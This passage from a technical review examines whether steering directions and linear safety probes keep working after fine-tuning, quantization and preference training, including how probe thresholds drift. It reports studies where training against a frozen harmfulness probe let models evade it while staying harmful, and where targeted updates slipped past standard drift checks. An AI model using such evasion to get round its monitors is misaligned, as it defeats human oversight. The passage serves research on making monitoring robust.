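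Losses in edit success varied as much between models as losses in steering did. On one set of factual questions, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of edits by 4.5% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2, relative to the rate before fine-tuning. The average drop over three models was 38% for full fine-tuning and 29% for LoRA.

Glass and colleagues expect steering edits to stay in the weights under LoRA too, though they tested only full fine-tuning. Results from factual edits suggest that keeping the edits in the weights wouldn't be enough to preserve the behaviour. But the comparison is only rough, because a factual edit changes one association, while a steering edit affects all of a matrix's output along a direction.

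### Preference training can work around a behaviour

An older study found something similar for a behaviour learned in pre-training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic. The MLP in each layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream, with weights that depend on the input. The researchers found vectors that promote toxic words and compared them before and after training.

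DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors, whose cosine similarity with their original versions stayed above 0.99. Instead, small changes across many earlier weights shifted the residual stream so that it triggered these vectors less strongly. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the vectors easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

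Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later showed that this explains only part of the effect. In four models, including GPT-2 Medium, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic vectors to their post-DPO levels. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the rest came from small shifts spread across the other MLP neurons. Roughly half of all the neurons moved the output towards toxicity and the other half moved it away, but the net effect was a reduction in toxicity.

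Lee and colleagues were therefore right that the toxic vectors survive, but suppressing them is only a small part of what DPO does, especially in the larger models. On either account, an operator who checked a steering edit by comparing the relevant weights before and after DPO would find them nearly identical and could miss a large change in behaviour. Neither group tested whether steering calibrated before DPO still had the same effect afterwards.

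### Applying a direction after training

Glass and colleagues also didn't reapply the steering direction after training. They suspect it no longer controls the behaviour that returned, in which case reapplying it wouldn't help. If it still does, the operator could reapply it.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, provide some indirect evidence. They extracted a safety direction from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and added it, as a small removable weight patch, to seven related public fine-tunes and the original base model. On average, these eight models scored 4.9 points below the Instruct model on safety tests, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. Without the base model, the average gap was 3.1 points.

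The eight models had lost an average of 4.2 points across four measures, which also covered cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability. The patch recovered 2.3 of those points. It worked less well on models derived from Qwen3-1.7B. Their safety had not fallen on average before the patch, and gains in safety came with larger increases in unnecessary refusals or larger losses in general ability.

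So a direction from one version can still influence models that other developers have fine-tuned, at least at this small scale. This fits the mixed results for directions applied while a model runs. But Han and Takahashi didn't start with steered models that had regained their old behaviour through training, which is the case Glass and colleagues leave open.

An operator can also take the steering direction from a model's weights instead of its activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at ICLR 2026, calls this contrastive weight steering. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, which gives weights $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$. Subtracting one from the other cancels any change the two copies share, and the difference $W_{+} - W_{-}$ is a direction in weight space. Adding or subtracting a multiple of it steers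 the model.

When fine-tuning on a specific task had made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests, weight steering partly reversed both changes while keeping the gains on the task. In other tests, it often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than activation steering before it began to damage the model's general ability. Weight steering takes more work to set up, because each behaviour needs two small training runs, whereas an activation direction needs only a set of contrasting prompts.

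## Do probes trained before an update still read the updated model?

Reading a property with an old direction is less demanding than steering with it, because reading only requires examples with and without the property to have different values along the direction, while steering requires later layers to still respond to a push along it. An old direction can therefore stop steering and still work as a probe. The reverse can also happen if an update adds so much unrelated variation along the direction that the probe can no longer tell the examples apart.

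Most of the studies below score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random example with the property a higher score than a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC uses no threshold, so it measures how well a probe still ranks examples, but not whether the old threshold still flags the right number.

A good test needs three scores: the old probe on the old model ($A_{old}$), the frozen probe on the updated model ($A_{frozen}$), and a new probe fitted on the updated model ($A_{refit}$). The share of the loss that refitting recovers is

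$$R = \frac{A_{refit} - A_{frozen}}{A_{old} - A_{frozen}}.$$

An $R$ close to 1 means the update moved the information, while an $R$ close to 0 means a linear probe can no longer find the lost information.

### A benchmark of twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four properties of a prompt:

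- Harmfulness: whether the prompt is harmful.
- Privacy: whether it contains personal information.
- Refusal-compliance: whether it is truly unsafe or only sounds unsafe, like a question about killing a computer process.
- High stakes: whether a synthetic prompt, built from a template, describes a high-stakes situation.

For each property, Duan took up to 1,000 prompts and used 70% of them for training. The probes were linear classifiers that read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, from layer 4 to layer 24. Duan fitted five probes at each layer, each on a different random subset of the training prompts, and then froze them.

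The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on a model whose weights are stored in 4 bits. The three LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction following, safe behaviour, and rewriting text to remove personal information, and the QLoRA adapter only for safe behaviour. Three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen.

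Duan evaluated 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and training subset. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
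| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a large drop. When Duan varied the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than how the operator serves the adapter.

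The fine-tuning results come from fewer independent cases than there are cells. All 720 LoRA cells come from six trained adapters, three per model. The merged cells reuse those six, and the QLoRA cells come from two. Cells from the same adapter share its quirks even when they use different layers or training subsets, so confidence intervals that treat the cells as independent are too narrow. Duan trained safety adapters with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed between seeds by up to 0.024, which is slightly less than the typical LoRA loss.

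The table doesn't establish Duan's further conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging, because the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data while the QLoRA figure covers only safety data. In a later experiment in the same paper, harmfulness probes degraded mainly under safety training and lost only 0.017 under privacy training. The extra damage seen with QLoRA could therefore come from the safety data rather than the 4-bit weights.

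### Why privacy probes failed most often

Large drops were about seven times as common for privacy probes as for refusal-compliance probes. This comparison includes quantized models, which make up a third of the cells but account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Under fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of privacy cells had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of refusal-compliance cells.

Some of this difference comes from how well each probe worked to begin with. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are $s$ standard deviations apart. Then

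$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an update shrinks $s$ by 10%, two classes that were far apart still barely overlap, while two that already overlapped become noticeably harder to tell apart. The last column below applies this formula to the median AUROC before the update.

| Property | AUROC before | Cells with a large drop | Median fall | Expected fall if $s$ shrinks by 10% |
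|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57% | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 8% | 0.005 | 0.007 |

A uniform 10% loss of separation would roughly reproduce the median falls for three of the four properties. The refusal-compliance probe may therefore owe much of its stability to having greater separation before the update. Privacy is an exception, because its separation would have to shrink by about 31% to produce its median fall.

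Duan offers two explanations for the exception. The first is that personal information is a narrow, surface-level property, which the model may represent along weak directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. The second is that some of the updates trained the model on text containing personal information. The second can't account for much of the loss, because in the later experiment privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under all three updates tested, including two that were safety training. The first is plausible, but Duan didn't measure which directions moved.

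### Refitting recovered most of the loss

Duan fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cells to test whether the updates had erased the information. The median recovery was 98%. Stale probes also recovered without new labels once Duan mapped the new activations back into the old model's coordinates, which would not work if the information were gone.

So in most of these cases, LoRA had moved the information without destroying it. The median can hide exceptions, and 42 cells is a small sample of the 752 large drops under fine-tuning. Still, if a probe fails on either of these two models after light fine-tuning, it is more likely that the probe needs refitting than that the model no longer represents the information.

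All these probes read prompts. In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan compared them with probes that read the model's response. AUROC fell by 0.082 for the response probes and 0.030 for the prompt probes. *From Simulation to Enaction* also found larger drift on a model's own output, so an operator who monitors responses should expect more drift than the main benchmark indicates.

### Why a stable refusal probe is compatible with a changed refusal direction

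In Du's experiments, the refusal direction from base Llama-3.1-8B barely steered Meta's Instruct model. In Duan's benchmark, the refusal-compliance probe was the most stable of the four. These results are compatible because Du tested steering, while Duan tested probes.

The refusal-compliance probe's labels record whether a prompt is unsafe, regardless of how the model responds, so the probe doesn't detect refusals despite its name. Models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could become much more willing to answer unsafe prompts and still represent them as unsafe.

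The probe also only reads the model's activations. Safety training could change how later layers turn a recognized unsafe prompt into a refusal without changing what the probe reads, so an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't show whether adding the probe's direction would still make the model refuse.

Finally, Duan applied small rank-16 adapters to models that were already instruction-tuned, while Du studied a much larger update by comparing a base model with its fully post-trained version.

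### Probes across released model versions

Larger updates don't always damage a probe more. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took probes that detect harmful prompts in one model and applied them to its updated version, using 16 pairs of public models. Some pairs were a base model and its instruction-tuned version, as with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Others were successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, or successive releases, such as Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

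In 18 comparisons, no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, no probe had gone stale, though some thresholds no longer worked. Google's post-training of Gemma 2 included RLHF with a learned reward model, so a harmfulness probe's ranking can evidently survive that kind of training.

Surprisingly, whole post-training pipelines disturbed these probes less than rank-16 adapters disturbed Duan's. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Shire and Kim report results at the layer that worked best on the old model, while Duan combines results from six fixed layers, including some where the probe may have been weak.

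How the researchers fitted the probes may also matter. Duan fitted each probe on at most about 600 prompts, in activation spaces with thousands of dimensions. With so few examples, many directions separate the training data perfectly. A strong penalty on the size of the probe's weights favours a direction close to the difference between the two class averages. With a weak penalty, the probe can rely on minor details of the old activations, which an update can easily disturb. Shire and Kim tuned this penalty on the old model and settled on strong values. If this explains why the results differ, an operator could make probes last longer by using a stronger penalty. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

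Shire and Kim describe several other studies that tested probes across post-training stages. *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, tested frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. *The base case*, another anonymous submission, trained probes on different checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and tested each on the others. The probes kept ranking prompts correctly, but their thresholds drifted. The drift was smaller when the starting checkpoint had already had some post-training.

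Both results fit Heidari and colleagues' finding that the direction for evaluation awareness in OLMo 3 rotated mainly during SFT. It is therefore most important to check old probes, like old steering directions, after SFT.

According to Shire and Kim, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models unchanged to their instruction-tuned successors and to distilled ones, which learn by imitating another model's output. The probes remained usable as judged by AUROC, and the angle between the old and new safety directions was a poor predictor of which ones would work.

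The formula for AUROC helps explain this. If noise is equal in all directions, turning a probe by 60 degrees halves its separation of the classes. A probe that started at 0.993 would still score 0.89, while one that started at 0.848 would fall to 0.70. So a strong probe can turn a long way before its ranking becomes useless.

Shire and Kim report that Das and Fioretto (2026) applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found lower accuracy at most layers. Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after other model updates. Shire and Kim's own harmfulness probe, however, kept its AUROC on the same pair of models. The two findings are compatible because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. Das and Fioretto were also building privacy guardrails, and privacy was the most fragile property in Duan's benchmark.

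### Post-training can make a property easier to read

A frozen probe can keep its old score and still do worse than a probe trained on the updated model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes (2026)* reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 7B and 32B than on the base models, whatever the number of training labels. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar improvement in OLMo-2-7B. When they probed for facts that the prompt had just stated, accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR.

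An operator who compares a frozen probe only with its own past score would miss any improvement available from refitting it. If the probe scored 0.79 both before and after SFT, it would seem unaffected, even though a new probe trained on the updated model could reach 0.95.

### A reinforcement learning run in which refitting did not recover everything

Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed an OLMo-3 7B variant through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Its developer had trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This family of variants starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training? (2026)*.

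Each prompt paired each of several names with a word, such as "lock" with "balance". After some distracting text, it ended with a question about which word belonged to one of the names. The probe read the activation at the last token and picked the answer from 25 possible words. The results are accuracies, and random guessing among all 25 words would score 4%.

Over the GRPO run, the accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With probes refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half. The median recovery in Duan's benchmark was 98%.

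The remaining loss could mean that the model no longer tracked some pairings, or that it stored them in a form that a linear probe reads less well. The model's accuracy on prompts with ten pairings fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 steps, which suggests a real decline in tracking. But Ravulapalli and Chadha also report that a refitted probe showed no clear trend during the same run, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 0.792. They caution that the gap between the frozen and refitted probes does not distinguish rotation from lost information.

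This result comes from one run on one narrow task, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally erases what probes read. In Shire and Kim's comparisons, the RLVR stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which followed SFT and DPO, left the ranking of harmful prompts almost unchanged. A pairing the model has to remember from one prompt is also a finer detail than whether the prompt is harmful.

In Shiromani's measurements, other RLVR runs that started directly from a base model barely changed the weights. If the update to this model was similarly small, the frozen probe's 15-point drop in accuracy shows that even a small weight update can make a probe less accurate.

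### Drift that is only partly a rotation

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied the shape of the drift in much smaller models. These appear to be eight-layer transformers with 256 numbers per activation, trained from scratch on 120,000 short stories built from templates. The templates show exactly which name, place or object each activation should contain.

After 1,500 further training steps, the performance of probes that had matched the model fell almost to chance with all three random seeds, but the information was still there. Dingeto fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant) on about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, and with this map the old probes worked as well as before.

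Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change it had to undo. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or shearing the space along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. Unlike rotation, stretching and shearing alter the angles between directions, so they could also disrupt an operator's corrections for cross-talk.

The evidence for this split is thin. It comes from three pairs of models, and only one pair compared an earlier and a later version of the same model. The other two pairs were models trained separately with different random seeds. Continued training of a tiny model that started from scratch is also closer to pre-training than to a routine update, so the near-total failure of the probes within 1,500 steps is weak evidence of how fast probes fail in a large, finished model.

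In a second experiment, Dingeto found a loss of linear readability that fitting new probes could not repair. During continued pre-training of Pythia-160M, Dingeto added a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for keeping certain words linearly readable in its activations. New probes could then detect those words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then trained the model on ordinary text without the extra term and fitted new probes at each checkpoint.

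| Steps without the extra term | Model trained with it | Model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

Most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps, while the readability that the model had developed without the extra term stayed the same. The likely reason is that ordinary training preserves what the model uses for its own predictions but does nothing to preserve anything else. Developers who train a model to expose some property to a monitor may therefore have to continue that training through every later update. In Dingeto's test, applying the extra term at every tenth step was enough to keep the AUROC at 0.85 to 0.90.

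### Training that targets the probe

Training a model against its own monitor is a harder case than a routine update, because the training rewards changes that make the monitor stop firing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* tests this on two chat models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. The researchers fitted a probe for harmful answers, then trained a LoRA adapter for 50 steps to push the activations of the model's own answers to the harmless side of the probe. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

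When the researchers kept the probe frozen, the model learned to evade it: the probe stopped flagging harmful answers, but their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead updated the probe after every training step, the model's answers became less harmful. Over those runs, the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, at which point it was almost unrelated to the original.

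The 90-degree rotation of the harmfulness direction and the failure of the frozen probe were observed in separate training runs, so the rotation may not explain the failure. In the runs with updated probes, the model moved away from each new probe in turn, which probably produced much of the rotation. In the runs with a frozen probe, the scores of harmful and harmless answers mainly fell together, until even the harmful answers scored below the fixed threshold.

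The two kinds of answer remained separable throughout. After training against a single frozen linear probe, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. So the old threshold failed first, even though this training pushed the model to hide the property.

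## Why can a probe still rank inputs correctly and yet fail at its threshold?

AUROC uses no threshold, but a probe's alarms depend on one. If an update adds 2 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But some harmless prompts that scored just below the threshold now score above it, so the probe flags them.

When an update adds the same vector to every activation, all of a linear probe's scores shift by the same amount, which depends on how much of that vector lies along the probe's direction. An update can also stretch the scores uniformly around their average. Both changes preserve the ranking, but either can move harmless prompts across the threshold.

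### How a shift changes the false-positive rate

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update. To flag 1% of them, the operator sets the threshold at

$$T = \mu_0 + 2.326\,\sigma_0,$$

because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. After the update, the mean is $\mu_1$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_1$. Write $m = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$ for the shift in old standard deviations and $r = \sigma_1/\sigma_0$ for the spread ratio. The share of harmless prompts above the old threshold is now

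$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.326 - m}{r}\right).$$

A shift of 0.27 doubles the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, a shift of 0.5 raises it to 3.4%, and a shift of 1 raises it to 9.2%. If the spread also grows by a fifth, a shift of 0.5 raises the rate to 6.4%.

The next table adds harmful prompts, whose scores have the same spread and average three standard deviations higher. Both groups shift together.

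| Shift | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

An upward shift in the probe's scores causes more false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous because the probe misses more harmful prompts, and harder to notice because it raises fewer alarms of any kind.

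For a threshold that allows 5% false positives, 1.645 replaces 2.326 in the formula, and a shift of 0.5 raises the false positive rate to 12.6%. That is 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times for the stricter threshold, but the shift adds about three times as many false alarms.

### What happened to thresholds in 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured this for the harmfulness probes whose AUROC had barely changed. For each model pair, they set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and applied it unchanged to the new one. They repeated each measurement over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. They measured two of the 16 updates with two datasets each, which makes 18 comparisons.

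In the first phase of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B v0.1 became an Instruct model. At that rate, the probe would flag about 1,500 of 10,000 harmless prompts instead of about 100. AUROC also changed most in this comparison, falling by 0.0058.

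The table gives 11 of the 18 comparisons. The rate change is the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one, averaged over the repeated divisions, so the value in the first row does not equal 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | Phase | Rate change | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | 1 | ×17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Instruct | 1 | ×6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
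| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (both base) | 1 | ×3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B to Instruct | 1 | ×3.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Instruct | 1 | ×1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B to SFT | 2 | ×5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B SFT to DPO | 2 | ×1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B DPO to Instruct | 2 | ×1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
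| Tülu 3 8B SFT to DPO | 2 | ×0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO to final | 2 | ×0.91 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | ×0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last row closely resembles a downward shift of one standard deviation in the normal model. The probe's detection rate halved, while its AUROC fell by only 0.004. In all ten comparisons where the false-positive rate doubled, the probe also detected more harmful prompts.

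The count of eight out of nine overstates the certainty of the first-phase result. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. Even before any update, the true rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. When Shire and Kim allowed for this on the dataset that covered all seven first-phase updates, only Mistral and Gemma 2 missed the 1% target by reliably more than the old model had. With a 5% target, six of the seven did, although fewer had doubled their rate than with the 1% target. A looser threshold is easier to measure because more prompts lie above it, but they found this doesn't fully explain the difference.

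Smaller calibration sets make the noise much worse. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which carries a frozen probe across fine-tuning on a few examples, set the threshold in one test on 100 benign prompts. At a 5% target, such a threshold depends on about five prompts, and the true rate would typically miss the target by two percentage points.

### The spread changes as well as the average

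Shire and Kim tested how much of the damage the changes in mean and spread explain, without assuming that scores are normally distributed. They rescaled the prompts' old scores to the new mean and standard deviation and counted how many crossed the threshold. In the second phase, for which they had preregistered their predictions, this method reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Using the new mean but the old standard deviation did so in 73%.

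Most of those cells had hardly changed, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 whose rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the mean and spread together succeeded in 77%, and the mean alone in 41%. In the first phase, the figures were 86% and 27%. So a common shift explains only part of the change, and an operator who corrects only the average will often leave the rate wrong. The calculation also uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change afterwards but can't forecast one.

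### Does the kind of update matter?

Shire and Kim warn against concluding from the contrast between the two phases that turning a base model into an Instruct model disturbs thresholds more than updating an Instruct model does, because almost everything else differed too. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, both versions received raw prompts without a chat template, and the probe averaged activations over all tokens. In the second phase, the Instruct models received prompts in their own chat templates, and the probe averaged over the user's message only. The second phase also used only one of the two datasets, and its updates were chosen by a rule fixed in advance, whereas the first phase had no written selection rule.

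The input text may matter as much as the weights. Both second-phase updates that doubled the false-positive rate also changed the input. OLMo 2 went from raw text to a chat template, and the Llama 3.1 template added a default system message. When Shire and Kim read the last token of the prompt instead of an average, the same Llama update at least halved the rate. That variant also used a newly selected layer, so the choice of token may not be the only cause. Still, keeping the same threshold after changing the chat template carries a similar risk to keeping it after changing the model.

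*The base case*, the anonymous submission on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, provides better evidence on this question. According to Shire and Kim, the researchers set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate and also tested them on fine-tuned versions of the final model. The thresholds drifted less when the starting checkpoint had already had some post-training. This agrees with the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 rows above, where the steps after SFT changed the rate by less than a quarter, and with Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe accuracies, which changed most between the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2. Switching from plain text to a chat template could contribute to the pattern in all three cases.

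### The direction of the shift matters more than its length

Shire and Kim ran a more controlled experiment, varying only the training data while keeping the model and prompt format fixed. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They measured how far the average layer 12 activation of harmless prompts moved, after scaling each coordinate by its standard deviation, and the cosine between that movement and the probe's direction.

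| Training data | Steps | Length of the shift | Cosine with the probe | Worst false-positive rate, as a multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | 1.6 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | 1.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 21.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 10.5 |

The last column gives the worst layer in each run. The average activation moved further after 25 steps on Alpaca than after 100 steps on safety data, yet the threshold held up far better on Alpaca. This is because the movement along the probe's direction (the shift's length times its cosine with the probe) was about 20 times as large in the safety run. Even in the safety run, the shift was almost perpendicular to the probe. Its cosine of 0.035 is near the top of the range expected for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, but the shift was long enough for that small component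 to move the scores.

Shire and Kim interpret the positive cosines as a sign that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They don't claim to have shown this, and each row comes from a single training run. In both datasets the threshold was further off after 25 steps than after longer training, so the old threshold may not hold even after a short fine-tune.

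### Which checks find the damage?

An operator who keeps the calibration prompts can run them through the updated model. Shire and Kim compared several ways of using the resulting scores on 156 cells from the first phase, each a combination of an update, a dataset and a layer. About two thirds of the cells were damaged, meaning that their false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

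The AUROC rule raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70, the cut-offs from Duan's benchmark. The estimated-rate rule applies the normal formula to the mean and standard deviation of the stored harmless prompts' scores, before and after the update, and raises an alarm if the result has doubled or halved. The direct count is the number of those prompts that now reach the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any change in distribution between the old and new scores.

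| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The general test flagged updates that did little damage, since scores can change without moving many prompts across the threshold. Representation similarity did no better. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled at the layer the probe used.

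The estimated rate is the better of the two alarms based only on a mean and a spread or on a whole distribution, but its 90% clearance rate comes from a sample in which damage was common. If only one update in ten damages a threshold, 100 updates would produce about nine correct alarms and nine false ones. A false alarm does little harm here, because the operator responds by measuring the rate more carefully.

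### What an average over harmless prompts can hide

The overall false-positive rate can stay stable while the rate for one kind of prompt changes a lot. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by only 17% on ordinary harmless prompts. On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately use alarming words, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many safe prompts as before. The Mistral update that produced the largest overall rise also increased the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged at layer 16 from 5% to 48%.

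Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, shows that a probe can score well on AUROC despite this weakness. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a separate set of benign prompts that sounded harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42%. At least some of these false positives had causes other than the updates, since Tsatsos used the classifier's default threshold instead of setting one for a target false-positive rate, and the probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm even before the updates.

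Harmless prompts also can't be used to measure directly how many harmful prompts the probe still catches. Shire and Kim trained updates designed to lower the probe's scores on a single category of harmful prompts. For one of three categories, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated rate check. Testing the probe on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category detected all three, although the researchers designed that test after seeing the attack. An operator who needs to know the detection rate therefore has to keep some harmful examples as well.

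Alarms may rise after an update because users' prompts have changed, rather than because of the update. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) kept the models fixed and set thresholds for 5% false positives on curated prompts. For one jailbreak detector, the false positive rate on real users' prompts was 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. Scoring the same stored prompts with both model versions isolates the update's effect, but the measured rate applies to real traffic only if the stored prompts resemble it.

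### A parallel with steering strength

A steering direction may likewise stay correct while its strength needs resetting. This is an inference from the geometry, since these probe studies did not steer any models.

Suppose a model starts to refuse when its activation along a refusal direction reaches 10, and harmless prompts average 4. Adding 6 brings the average prompt to that point. If an update raises the average to 6, adding 4 is enough, and adding 6 overshoots to 12 even though the direction has not changed. The results of Heidari and colleagues are consistent with this, because the effect of steering changed between the later OLMo 3 checkpoints while the direction stayed almost the same.

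After an update, a probe's threshold and a steering strength need different checks. A probe's false-positive rate depends only on its scores, so the operator can measure it by running stored prompts through the new model. The effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond, so to find the right strength, the operator has to steer the new model and measure its behaviour.

Some operators may steer a model only when a probe fires, for example by pushing it towards refusal on prompts that look harmful. After an update like Mistral's, such a system would steer about 15 times as many harmless conversations as intended, even if the steering direction and strength were still right.

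## Does quantization disturb a steering basis less than fine-tuning does?

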